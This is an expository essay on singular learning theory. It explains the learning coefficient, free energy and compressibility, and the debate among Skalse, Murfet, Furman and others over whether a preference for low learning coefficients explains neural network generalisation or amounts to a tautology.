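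A weakness of norm and curvature as measures of complexity is that they can differ between parameter settings that compute the same function. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b computes f(x) = abx, so the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. If the true function is f(x) = x and the inputs are scaled so that the excess loss is (ab − 1)², the second setting has about fifty times the squared norm of the first (about 100 versus 2) and about fifty times the curvature across the valley of minimum loss (about 200 versus 4). ReLU networks allow the same kind of rescaling at every hidden neuron.

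Counting non-zero weights has a similar problem. Changing a dead neuron's outgoing weights from zero to large values changes the count but not the function. The learning coefficient λ avoids these problems, and it has the same value at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

### How fast the volume shrinks

Let L(θ) be the average loss over the whole data distribution, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. (All logarithms here are natural unless marked otherwise.) Let θ* be a setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. The *excess loss* of a nearby setting is E(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ*). Now define

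V(ε) = ∫ 1[E(θ) ≤ ε] p(θ) dθ,

taking the integral over that neighbourhood. V(ε) is the prior volume of the settings that are worse than θ* by at most ε. The integral is like the one for P(f), except that θ no longer has to compute f exactly. It only has to do nearly as well.

As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, which geometers call the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. The whole number m is its *multiplicity*, and c is a constant. The law holds if the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and if the prior density is positive around θ*. It follows from a theorem about singularities that Hironaka proved in 1964 and Watanabe first applied to learning.

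A few small cases show how the exponent arises.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, uniform between −1 and 1, and its excess loss is E(θ) = θ². The excess loss is at most ε when θ lies between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2). Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

In a regular model, different settings always make different predictions, and any small change in the parameters changes the predictions to first order. Near the best setting, the excess loss behaves like a sum of d squares, one for each parameter. The settings with excess loss at most ε fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If the loss is steeper in some directions than in others, the ball becomes an ellipsoid, which changes c but not λ.

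In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives an example with ten parameters where the loss is the sum of the squares of only eight of them. The other two are unused, so changing them doesn't affect the loss, and λ is 8/2 = 4 instead of 5.

*A product of two parameters.* Take f(x) = abx again, but let the true function be zero, so that E = a²b². The loss is now zero along both axes of the (a, b) plane. With a and b uniform between −1 and 1, the excess loss is at most ε when |ab| ≤ √ε, and integrating over the square gives

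V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

So λ = 1/2, as with one squared parameter, but m = 2. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the volume is 0.056, compared with 0.01 for the single squared parameter.

Let E = θ⁴. Only θ = 0 has zero excess loss, so there are no free directions. But the loss rises very slowly near θ = 0, so V(ε) = ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. The learning coefficient therefore depends on how slowly the loss rises as well as on the number of free directions.

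*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) relates λ to sparsity in the same way. If only k weights are active and the model restricted to them is regular, λ is about k/2. If the restricted model is singular, λ can be much smaller.

An equivalent definition uses the function ζ(s) = ∫ E(θ)^s p(θ) dθ. This integral becomes infinite as s falls to −λ, and m measures how fast it grows. For the single square, ζ(s) = 1/(2s + 1), which is infinite at s = −1/2. For the product, ζ(s) = 1/(2s + 1)², where the exponent 2 is the multiplicity. According to *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), local values of λ in the interior of parameter space do not change under smooth (more exactly, analytic), reversible changes of coordinates. Rescaling a by 10 and b by 1/10 is such a change, which is why λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

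The learning coefficient λ and the prior probability P(f) measure different things. Suppose the loss of the seven-bit network, whose outputs are exactly 0 or 1, is the fraction of the 128 rows it gets wrong. Once ε is below 1/128, only settings that produce the exact table qualify, so V(ε) stays at P(f) as ε shrinks further. The exponent λ is therefore zero for every table that has any prior volume. A table that fills half of parameter space and one that fills a trillionth of it have the same λ and differ only in the constant. For λ to distinguish between functions, the loss has to vary continuously with the weights, as it does when the network outputs probabilities.

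### Free energy and the BIC

The learning coefficient affects learning through the *free energy*, defined for n training examples as

F_n = −log ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The integral is the probability the model assigns to the training labels, averaged over the prior. A lower free energy means the model predicted the labels better.

A setting with excess loss ε makes the n examples less probable than θ* does by a factor of about e^(−nε). This factor is near 1 if ε is well below 1/n and near 0 if ε is well above it. The settings that still matter after n examples are therefore roughly those with excess loss below 1/n, and their prior volume is V(1/n). The integral is about e^(−nL) × V(1/n), where L is the average loss of θ* on the examples. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula,

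F_n = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the first two terms become nL + (d/2) log n. This is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which statisticians use to compare models of different sizes.

The BIC gives absurd results for neural networks. The network with three hidden layers in the random-label experiment has 1,735,178 parameters and 50,000 training images, so its BIC penalty is about 9.4 million. A model that guesses uniformly among the ten classes has a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000. By this criterion one should throw the network away even if it fits every label perfectly. If we replace d/2 by λ and take the formula at face value, the network does better than guessing once λ is below about 10,600. (Neither formula has a guarantee at this sample size, since both describe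 the limit of large n.)

The same formula applies to separate regions of one parameter space. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F_n), where F_n is the free energy computed over that region alone. Suppose regions A and B contain equally accurate settings and have the same multiplicity, but λ is 17 in A and 18 in B. Then the posterior odds in favour of A are n times the ratio of A's constant c to B's. If B's constant is 10,000 times as large as A's, B is more probable up to 10,000 examples and A is more probable after that. Because the constants stay fixed as n grows, the region with the lower λ eventually has almost all the probability.

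When the regions differ in accuracy, the term nL eventually matters more as n grows. Suppose A's λ is 5 lower than B's, but its loss is 0.001 higher per example. Ignoring the constants, A is preferred up to about 54,500 examples, where 0.001n overtakes 5 log n, and B after that. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) calls this sudden move from a simpler solution to a more accurate one a phase transition.

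The learning coefficient also appears in the formula for error on new data. The Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. For large n, its expected excess loss is about λ/n, which is d/(2n) in a regular model. Murfet stressed to Filan that this isn't the test error of one network trained by SGD, and that nobody has systematically worked out how the two are related.

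How large n must be is a separate problem. Murfet's group estimated the individual terms for a small network and found that the constant term was not negligible at the sample sizes they used. In the a²b² example, the crossing point at the origin should eventually dominate because m = 2 there. The central box with |a| and |b| below 0.1 covers 1 per cent of the square. It contains 3 per cent of V(ε) at ε = 10⁻², 18 per cent at 10⁻⁴, and 55 per cent at 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about a hundred million examples. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a non-analytic loss on which a random walk does not stay near the most singular point. ReLU networks also have non-analytic losses, although smooth activation functions can approximate ReLU.

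### The cost of refining a setting

In his reply to Skalse, Murfet says that λ measures how many bits it takes to improve a parameter setting that is already almost right. If one knows a setting with excess loss below 1/n, λ determines how much more information it takes to specify one with excess loss below 1/(n + 1). He rejects the interpretation of a low λ as a wide basin.

By the volume law, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so specifying the smaller region within the larger one takes about λ bits. In a regular model with ten parameters, this is five bits, or half a bit per parameter, because each parameter's range shrinks by a factor of √2. In the fourth-power example, it is a quarter of a bit.

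Murfet calls this a "microscopic" statement, in contrast to a "macroscopic" one about how much of parameter space a basin occupies. The basin's size affects only the constant term of the free energy. Two basins on a long line show the difference. The first is a very shallow bowl with E = θ²/10,000. The second has E = θ⁴, with θ measured from that basin's centre.

| Tolerance ε | Half-width of the shallow bowl (λ = 1/2) | Half-width of the fourth-power basin (λ = 1/4) |
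|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the first basin looks ten times as wide as the second. A Bayesian learner would also prefer the first basin until it had seen about a hundred million examples, at which point the basin with the lower λ becomes the larger one. Hoogland likewise warns that describing low λ as "broader" can mislead. Skalse replied that he still thinks of λ as a kind of local flatness.

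Bits also come into the result of Urdshals and colleagues. Suppose a sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who has the same network architecture. The sender first describes a setting of the network and then sends the data in a code based on its predictions. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the true distribution is one that the network can express, there is a code of this type whose length exceeds the ideal by

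λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

up to a bounded remainder. The code gives short descriptions to distributions that occupy a large volume of parameter space. Like the Occam term ln 1/P(h), its length is a model-relative complexity, because it leaves out the cost of describing the architecture.

### A spare neuron

A commenter on Skalse's post proposed a case in which low λ does correspond to a simpler function. A network of width 3 generates the data, and the learner uses a network of width 4.

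For example, a network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of four tanh neurons, one output and no biases has 44 weights, because each hidden neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the true function needs all four neurons, the data generally determine all 44 weights, apart from reordering the neurons and flipping signs, so λ = 44/2 = 22.

If three neurons are enough, the learner can set the fourth neuron's outgoing weight to zero. The neuron's ten incoming weights then have no effect and can take any values. The data still fix the 33 weights of the other neurons and this one outgoing weight, so λ = 34/2 = 17.

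The fourth neuron can be redundant in other ways. If its incoming weights are the same as the third neuron's, any split of the outgoing weight between the two gives the same function. If its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, either group can change without affecting the function, but not both together, as in the a²b² example.

A network of width 3 learning the same function would have λ = 33/2 = 16.5. The extra neuron therefore adds only ½ log n to the free energy, or about 3.5 for a thousand examples. The BIC would add 38, because it counts all eleven of the neuron's weights. A network can therefore be much larger than its task requires without the penalty that classical statistics would predict.

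The commenter concluded that networks learn simple data more easily than complex data, "assuming thin neural nets count as simple". Skalse asked whether this just assumes that the network's bias matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. Skalse replied that the two assumptions are equivalent if networks favour functions that small networks can compute, which he thinks is fairly easy to justify. But simplicity in this example still depends on how many neurons a function needs. A function with a short but very slow program, such as the g whose smallest circuit has over 30,000 gates, may need a very wide network, which would leave no spare neurons to lower λ.

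### One function, several learning coefficients

Skalse writes in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that it is a "type error" to say that a function has a low RLCT. The same function can have a high RLCT in one architecture and a low one in another.

Two one-parameter models show this. The first is f(x) = θx and the second is f(x) = θ³x, with θ between −1 and 1 in both. They can express exactly the same functions. Suppose the true function is zero and the excess loss is the square of the error in the slope. The excess loss is then θ² in the first model, which gives λ = 1/2, and θ⁶ in the second, which gives λ = 1/6. Settings with excess loss below 10⁻⁶ make up a thousandth of the first parameter space and a tenth of the second.

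If the true slope is 1/2, both models have λ = 1/2. So the second model favours the zero function over x/2, while the first treats them alike. Now change the second model to f(x) = (1/2 + θ³)x. It has λ = 1/6 for x/2 and λ = 1/2 for the zero function, the opposite order. Nothing about the two functions has changed, only the rule that assigns them to parameters. (Skalse's own example does the same with polynomials.)

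Even within one model, parameter settings that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients. Suppose the slope is θ²(θ − 1) and the true function is zero. Both θ = 0 and θ = 1 compute the zero function. Near θ = 1, the excess loss grows as the square of the distance from 1, which gives λ = 1/2. Near θ = 0, it grows as the fourth power of the distance from 0, which gives λ = 1/4. If the function needs a single coefficient in this model, it is 1/4, because the region around θ = 0 has the larger volume at small tolerances.

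λ also depends on the data distribution. If a pixel is black in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the loss. If new images arrive in which the pixel varies, those weights do affect the loss, and λ can go up even though the network and its weights are unchanged. A value of λ therefore describes a setting θ* in a given model, with a given true function and input distribution. The charge of tautology relies on λ's dependence on the model.

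### Estimating λ in large networks

Exact values of λ are known only for special models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss in two variables with rational coefficients. Miki Aoyagi has derived the values for deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinear step. For other large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling.

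The estimator that Urdshals and colleagues use draws settings θ near θ* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(θ) − (γ/2) |θ − θ*|²).

Here L_n is the loss on the sample, β controls how strongly the loss restricts the draws, and γ keeps them close to θ*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at θ*).

This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the density of settings with excess loss exactly ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this density by e^(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. So at a given β, a setting has a high λ̂ if small random changes to its weights raise the loss a lot.

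Researchers cannot feasibly draw such samples exactly for a large network, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each ordinary gradient step. Murfet told Filan that he had been very pessimistic about this method, but it gave relatively accurate values for deep linear networks with up to a hundred million parameters. He has "basically no idea" whether the absolute values are right for language models, and he trusts changes in the estimate more.

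Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for language models with millions to billions of parameters, values they describe as unrealistic. The estimates also vary with β, and the one setting that theory recommends, 1/log n, was too small to give stable results. Because the draws use a fixed β rather than a limit, λ̂ describes the landscape at a certain resolution. For related reasons, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues for naming the quantities that people observe, such as heat capacity, and relying less on the singular limit.

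### Does λ track compressibility?

If λ measures how precisely one has to specify the weights, a network with a higher λ should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument for this. Round every weight to a grid with spacing h, so that each cell of the grid has volume h^d. Rounding should be harmless as long as a cell is no larger than the region of good settings, whose volume is about ε^λ. Solving h^d = ε^λ for h gives a requirement of about

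(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. The argument is informal because a cube can be smaller than a long, thin valley and still stick out of it.

They tested the prediction on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They took checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels, and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimate λ̂, with an R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect fit.

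Other forms of compression gave less tidy results:

- *Replacing weight matrices by products of smaller ones.* Models with higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less of this, but the relationship flattened out late in the training of the largest model.
- *Adding noise in proportion to each weight.* Tolerance mostly fell as λ̂ rose. With noise of the same size for every weight the pattern was more complicated, perhaps because the weights themselves change in size during training.
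- *Removing attention heads at random and retraining for 1,000 steps.* The loss curves were too uneven to compare with λ̂.

The fit for rounding is weaker evidence than its R² of 0.98 suggests. Both λ̂ and the number of levels rise during training, so anything else that rises steadily might fit about as well. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. A tolerance of 0.5 is also very large for a quantity defined in the limit of small ε, although other tolerances gave similar results. The fits also don't confirm the formula's numerical values. With λ̂ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The experiment supports only the claim that, within a training run, checkpoints with higher λ̂ are harder to compress.

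*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimates the algorithmic complexity of the weights themselves and finds that it falls as networks train, whereas λ̂ mostly rises during training in Pythia. Both results can be right because they concern different information. Freshly initialised weights are random numbers, so an exact copy of them takes many bits, but replacing them with other random numbers would hardly change the loss. Training can make the weights more regular, so that fewer bits are needed to store them exactly, while also making the network's performance depend more on their precise values.

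## The objection that the parameter explanation is a tautology

Because the learning coefficient of a setting depends on the model, a preference for low learning coefficients does not by itself lead to functions that are simple in the ordinary sense. The same is true of any other model-relative complexity. Taken alone, the preference supports only this argument:

1. Learning favours parameter settings that are simple in the model's own terms.
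2. A function is cheap for the model if such settings compute it.
3. So learning favours functions that are cheap for the model.

The second line only defines the word "cheap", and the third follows from the other two. No line mentions neural networks, so the conclusion applies equally to learners that generalise badly.

We can turn the seven-bit network into such a learner by adding one fixed operation after the last layer. The operation flips the network's output on every input where r, the table of 128 coin tosses, has a 1. The parameter settings that used to compute the table of zeros now compute r, and vice versa. The parameters and their prior have not changed, so r now has exactly the share of parameter space that the zeros had. If the network outputs probabilities, the learning coefficients carry over in the same way. The scrambled network therefore retains any preference for simple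 parameters that the original had, to the same degree.

If we train the scrambled network on 64 rows of the all-zeros table, the layers before the flip must reproduce r on those rows. On the other rows their outputs are unrelated to r, so after the flip each prediction has a 1/2 chance of being right. The original network does much better because constant tables take up a comparatively large share of its parameter space. Although nobody would build the scrambled network, since its wiring has to contain r, all three lines of the argument are true of it, so they can't explain why the original network does well.

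The missing premise is that functions this model can express with simple parameters are also simple by a standard independent of the model, such as Kolmogorov complexity or Lempel-Ziv length. This is plausible for the original network but false for the scrambled one. The premise is about the parameter-function map, so the evidence for it has to come from that map.

### Every prior defines a code

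It is always possible to describe a learner's favourite functions as simple, because any prior over functions doubles as a code, as in the Occam bound. The exact length of the codeword for f is

ℓ(f) = ⌈−log₂ P(f)⌉ bits.

Because ℓ(f) is rounded up, 2^−ℓ(f) is at most P(f), so the sum of 2^−ℓ(f) over all functions is at most 1. Kraft's inequality, a basic result of coding theory, then guarantees that there are codewords of these lengths in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, four functions with prior probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111.

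If f and g both fit the training data perfectly, the data leave their relative probabilities unchanged, so

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g) = 2^(−log₂ P(g) − (−log₂ P(f))).

Each extra bit of code length halves a function's posterior probability. "Among the functions that fit, prefer the one with the shortest description" is therefore a correct account of any Bayesian learner. If the first and last of the four functions swap probabilities, they also swap codewords, and the learner still prefers the shortest. (Under a flat prior all the codewords are equally long and the learner has no preference.)

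For a neural network, a function that fills 1/1,024 of parameter space has a ten-bit codeword. In the scrambled network, r has the codeword that belonged to the table of zeros. Sterkenburg makes the general point in *Solomonoff Induction* that every predictor has some simplicity bias, because every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length. Simplicity is relative to a code, just as high probability is relative to a distribution.

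A claim of simplicity bias therefore avoids tautology only if it compares −log₂ P(f) with a measure that one can compute without knowing P, such as Lempel-Ziv length. The length of a function's codeword in the network's own code does not qualify.

### Skalse's objection and Murfet's two questions

Skalse raised this objection against singular learning theory in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023). He argues that one must understand a learner's inductive bias to understand how it generalises. In a Bayesian learner, the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map determine that bias. He says singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so it cannot explain generalisation. He offers as a counterexample a polynomial model that meets the theory's assumptions but favours the more complicated of two polynomials that fit the data.

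He calls the theory's result on generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". On his reading, it guarantees good performance only relative to the learner's implicit prior, which is of little use unless that prior matches the problems people expect to face in the world.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that he found this puzzling. The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions, so the theory does take the map into account. The polynomial example relies on this, since the complicated polynomial has a low λ only because of the unusual map that Skalse chose.

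Foré is right about λ, but Skalse's point still holds for the theorem. The expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner is about λ/n under any suitable map, and we have to work out λ separately for each case. We can't tell from the theorem which functions have a low λ in a neural network.

However, the phrase "sleight of hand" understates the result. The theorem applies to each true distribution separately, with its own λ, rather than averaging over targets drawn from the learner's prior. For the model f(x) = θ³x with a thousand examples, the expected excess loss is about 0.00017 if the true slope is zero, where λ is 1/6, and about 0.0005 if the true slope is 1/2, where λ is 1/2. The learner does well in both cases, and better on the target with the smaller λ. Whether the targets in real datasets have small λ for real networks remains open.

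Murfet accepted the objection's main technical point. In the comments on Skalse's post, he wrote that one can certainly imagine a learner for which refining a nearly correct setting is very easy near the function x² and prohibitively difficult near the zero function. The rest of their exchange centred on his distinction between two questions: how models with more parameters than data can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do.

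Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering (i). Three things remain unsettled: whether the limit of infinite data is a good guide to real sample sizes, how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether a technical condition on the variance of the loss holds in the cases of interest. Skalse is willing to grant (i), though he doesn't find it very mysterious. He says an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, so having more hypotheses than data is not a problem in itself.

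On (ii), Murfet conceded that the theory is far from an answer. He could list only a few results specific to neural networks: learning coefficients for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's work on deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded no matter how many layers the network has. He added that nobody understands what separates neural networks from other singular models, or what people mean when they call a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism and that he "could not have described it better".

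Murfet defended the title of Carroll's introductory post, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, in a narrow sense, since networks treated as Bayesian learners obey the free-energy formula. Skalse asked whether his polynomial model would then obey Occam's razor too. It would, because the formula also covers that model, so obeying Occam's razor in this sense does not distinguish good learners from bad ones. Murfet agreed that readers could get the wrong impression and called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair. He had met people at a workshop in Berkeley who believed that the theory had somehow settled (ii).

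Murfet did not concede that the theory is irrelevant to (ii). If one draws a single parameter setting from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is roughly

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n.

L₀ is the loss of the best setting, and ν is the *singular fluctuation*, which depends on how much predictions for the data vary across settings in the posterior. Question (ii) then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data.

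The largest network in the random-label experiment has 1,735,178 parameters. In a regular model of the same size that can express the truth, λ and ν are each half the number of parameters. With 50,000 images, the second term would be about 35 per image, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. If λ + ν were 500, the term would be 0.01. The formula is a large-n approximation, so the figure of 35 mainly shows that a regular model of this size is far outside the range where the formula holds. Skalse agreed that the reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but he expects faster progress from studying the parameter-function map directly, which is where his own explanation starts.

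Carroll and Skalse disagreed less than the title of Skalse's post suggests. Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and guessed that λ and Kolmogorov complexity correlate reasonably well in practice. Skalse accepted both remarks and said that low λ is "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But he claims that this correlation is an additional assumption and does not follow from the mathematics of singular learning theory.

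### What a theorem about the model can explain

Another commenter objected that Skalse had treated two distinct notions of complexity as one. The commenter was probably Dmitry Vaintrob, since the comment mentions joint work with Nina Rimsky, and Murfet elsewhere credits Vaintrob and Rimsky with a post on modular addition. The commenter accepted Skalse's description of the generalisation bound but called the result non-trivial, comparing the theory with the principle that light takes a locally fastest route through a medium. That route need not be the simplest, yet the principle makes testable predictions. In the same way, the commenter argued, a network's learning bias should be understood relative to its weights, and Kolmogorov complexity may be of little help in studying how it learns.

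Skalse answered that the theorem is non-trivial in the sense that its proof is long, but that it reveals little about what networks do. This seems too dismissive. Given the learning coefficients and losses of two regions of parameter space, the theory predicts which region a Bayesian learner will prefer and at what sample size it will switch. Because this prediction can fail, the theorem is not a tautology. Murfet regards the work on modular addition as evidence that such a switch occurs there.

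But the comparison with light also shows the limits of the parameter explanation. Predicting that a ray will travel in a straight line requires knowing that the glass has the same refractive index throughout, and predicting that a network will learn a simple function likewise requires information about the parameter-function map. The tautology appears when someone uses the theorem without that information and calls a function "simple" because this model can represent it with simple parameters.

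The spare-neuron argument does provide such information, since it identifies the favoured functions as those that a smaller network can compute. It makes two assumptions, that networks favour functions with small implementations and that such functions occur in the world. We can check the first by studying networks and the second by studying data. Skalse's worry that the argument assumes its own conclusion would be justified if it made only one assumption. Any explanation of generalisation, including Skalse's own, needs some assumption of the second kind.

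A commenter in the same discussion replied that Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect, since it depends on the choice of reference machine. On this view, a class of models corresponds to the reference machine, and only the relative complexities of functions within one class matter. The commenter offered a "wild conjecture" that learning coefficients in two model classes agree up to a constant after a suitable increasing function converts one scale into the other. Skalse pointed out that this is trivially true as stated. In each class, λ has a lowest and a highest value (at least if the parameter space is closed and bounded), so a large enough constant always works.

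The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity is more informative because complexities can grow without limit while the constant stays fixed. Its proof also relies on an interpreter, which has no equivalent here because a network of fixed size generally can't imitate an arbitrary other network. The original and the scrambled seven-bit networks can each express almost every table, yet they rank r and the table of zeros in opposite orders. But two universal machines can also disagree about tables this small, so Kolmogorov complexity has the advantage only for larger objects.

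### Furman's warning and the effective program

Furman, who is sympathetic to the explanation, raised the same objection in January 2026. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) defends the hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that account for the data. In the comments, he says that the parameter-function map is strongly biased toward simple functions, "basically for SLT reasons", but warns that "one has to be careful here to avoid saying something tautological". He is warning against inferring a simplicity bias directly from a preference for low learning coefficients.

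Furman's own account puts a third layer between parameters and functions. He compares a network to a programmable chip, a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration file has the same length, but the circuits differ greatly in complexity because a configuration can leave large parts of the chip unused. In a network, dead neurons and other redundant structure have the same effect. The *effective program* is what remains when one disregards them. Furman holds that learning favours simple effective programs, and that this describes learning better than saying it favours simple functions.

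The commenter Artemy objected that generalisation depends on the function alone. A lookup table and a trigonometric method for modular addition give the same answers if they compute the same function. Furman replied that the learner never deals with functions directly. A function has low Kolmogorov complexity if any short program computes it, but gradient descent has access only to its current implementation and nearby parameter settings.

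The model f(x) = abx supports his claim. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for (a, b) both compute f(x) = x. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the loss is (ab − 2)². One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the first setting's slope to about 1.04 and the second's to about 3.00. The two settings started with the same function and the same loss, but now differ in both because their gradients were different.

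So an account of how training proceeds needs to refer to implementations, but this leaves open which functions training ends up with. If someone showed that training favours short effective programs, with length measured in a fixed programming language, the missing premise would follow almost immediately. The effective program would itself be a program for f, so K(f) could exceed its length by at most a constant. But measuring the size of an effective program by the redundancy of the weights around it gives low-λ settings simple programs by definition, and the original problem returns.

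Furman acknowledges that no adequate definition exists yet. Programs are discrete, while a network's behaviour changes smoothly with its weights. As the weights move from a setting that contains a subroutine to one that lacks it, there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. He suspects that the geometry of redundant parameters will eventually provide the definition. He also argues that the parameter-function map must account for most of what makes learning succeed, but says that this has "merely located the mystery, not resolved it".

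He agrees with the critics that a full explanation requires both a learner with a simplicity bias and real tasks that tend to have simple solutions. The second condition is a fact about the world, so he thinks it makes no sense without a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on the model.

### Does Solomonoff induction justify Occam's razor?

Furman's ideal learner is *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It appears to offer both an independent measure of simplicity and a proof that preferring simplicity works. To define it, feed a universal machine an endless series of fair coin tosses as its program. The probability that the output begins with a given sequence σ is

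Q(σ) = Σ 2^−|ρ|,

where the sum runs over the shortest inputs ρ that make the machine print σ, meaning those with no unnecessary bits at the end, and |ρ| is the length of ρ. Sequences with short programs are therefore more probable. To predict the next bit, one compares Q(σ0) with Q(σ1).

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs a two-step argument for Occam's razor. First, Solomonoff predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity. Second, Solomonoff proved that they are reliable, meaning that their predictions converge to the true probabilities. It seems to follow that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

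Sterkenburg rejects the conclusion by describing the same predictors in another way. Each is also a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. These hypotheses are all the *effective* sources of data, those whose probabilities a computer can approximate ever more closely from below. A Bayesian mixture converges to the truth whenever the true source is among its hypotheses. Solomonoff's theorem therefore amounts to the claim that a predictor that assumes the source is effective will be reliable if that assumption is true. Sterkenburg concludes that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as the assumption that the source is effective, and that the argument does not justify Occam's razor.

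In a later chapter, Sterkenburg adds that even the link with program length depends on how the predictors are described. If the coin flips that generate a program are biased, its probability no longer depends on its length alone, but varying the machine still yields the same family of predictors. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), he also criticizes the idea of simplicity as compressibility.

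Furman makes a related criticism in a footnote. Some supposed proofs that Solomonoff induction is optimal begin by assuming that the data come from a process of low Kolmogorov complexity, which he calls "completely circular". He prefers a proof that makes no assumption about the source. Let the mixture give predictor i the weight w(i). Since the mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum that includes w(i) times predictor i's probability, it is at least that large. Taking logarithms gives

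total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of predictor i + log₂ 1/w(i).

If predictor i has weight 2^−20, the mixture never falls more than 20 bits behind it, however long the sequence is.

This avoids the circularity, but the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. It holds for any positive weights that add up to at most 1. Someone could give a predictor with a 1,000-bit program the weight 2^−20 and one with a 20-bit program the weight 2^−1,000, and the mixture would then have the tighter guarantee relative to the longer program. The choice of weights hardly matters over a million predictions, because a deficit of 1,000 bits is only a thousandth of a bit per prediction. But it matters a great deal over a hundred, since guessing fifty-fifty every time loses only 100 bits in total. The puzzle about neural networks also concerns amounts of data small enough for the prior to matter.

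The guarantee also does not cover any learner that one could run. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then does no better than guessing, although the sequence follows a rule. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The argument does not apply to the mixture over all computable predictors, but only because no computer can calculate that mixture.

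Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that computable approximations are good enough and that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2023) argues that these two replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions.

This affects the suggestion that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg points out that any computable learning method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. The scrambled network would count too. The suggestion becomes testable only if one fixes the machine before examining the network and compares the network's bias with program lengths on that machine.

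## Models in which simple parameters give complex functions

We can easily write down parameter-function maps in which simple parameters give functions that are not simple by a standard independent of the map. In small polynomial models, we can calculate almost exactly which functions a learner prefers. With a modified neural network, we can make the preferred function arbitrarily complex.

### A quartic with fifteen parameters

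The polynomial model in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* has fifteen parameters and computes polynomials of degree four or lower. Skalse corrected it after readers commented, moving the training point from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and reversing the order of the parameters. The discussion implies this corrected form:

f(x) = θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄θ₅ + θ₆θ₇θ₈θ₉ x + θ₁₀θ₁₁θ₁₂ x² + θ₁₃θ₁₄ x³ + θ₁₅ x⁴.

The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both pass through (1, 1). Skalse considers 1 the better guess because it is simpler, but he says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. Setting θ₁₅ to 1 and every other parameter to zero gives x⁴, and any one of the other fourteen parameters can then change on its own without affecting the function. For the model to compute 1, the first five parameters must multiply to 1 and θ₁₅ must be zero, so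 at most nine parameters can change on their own.

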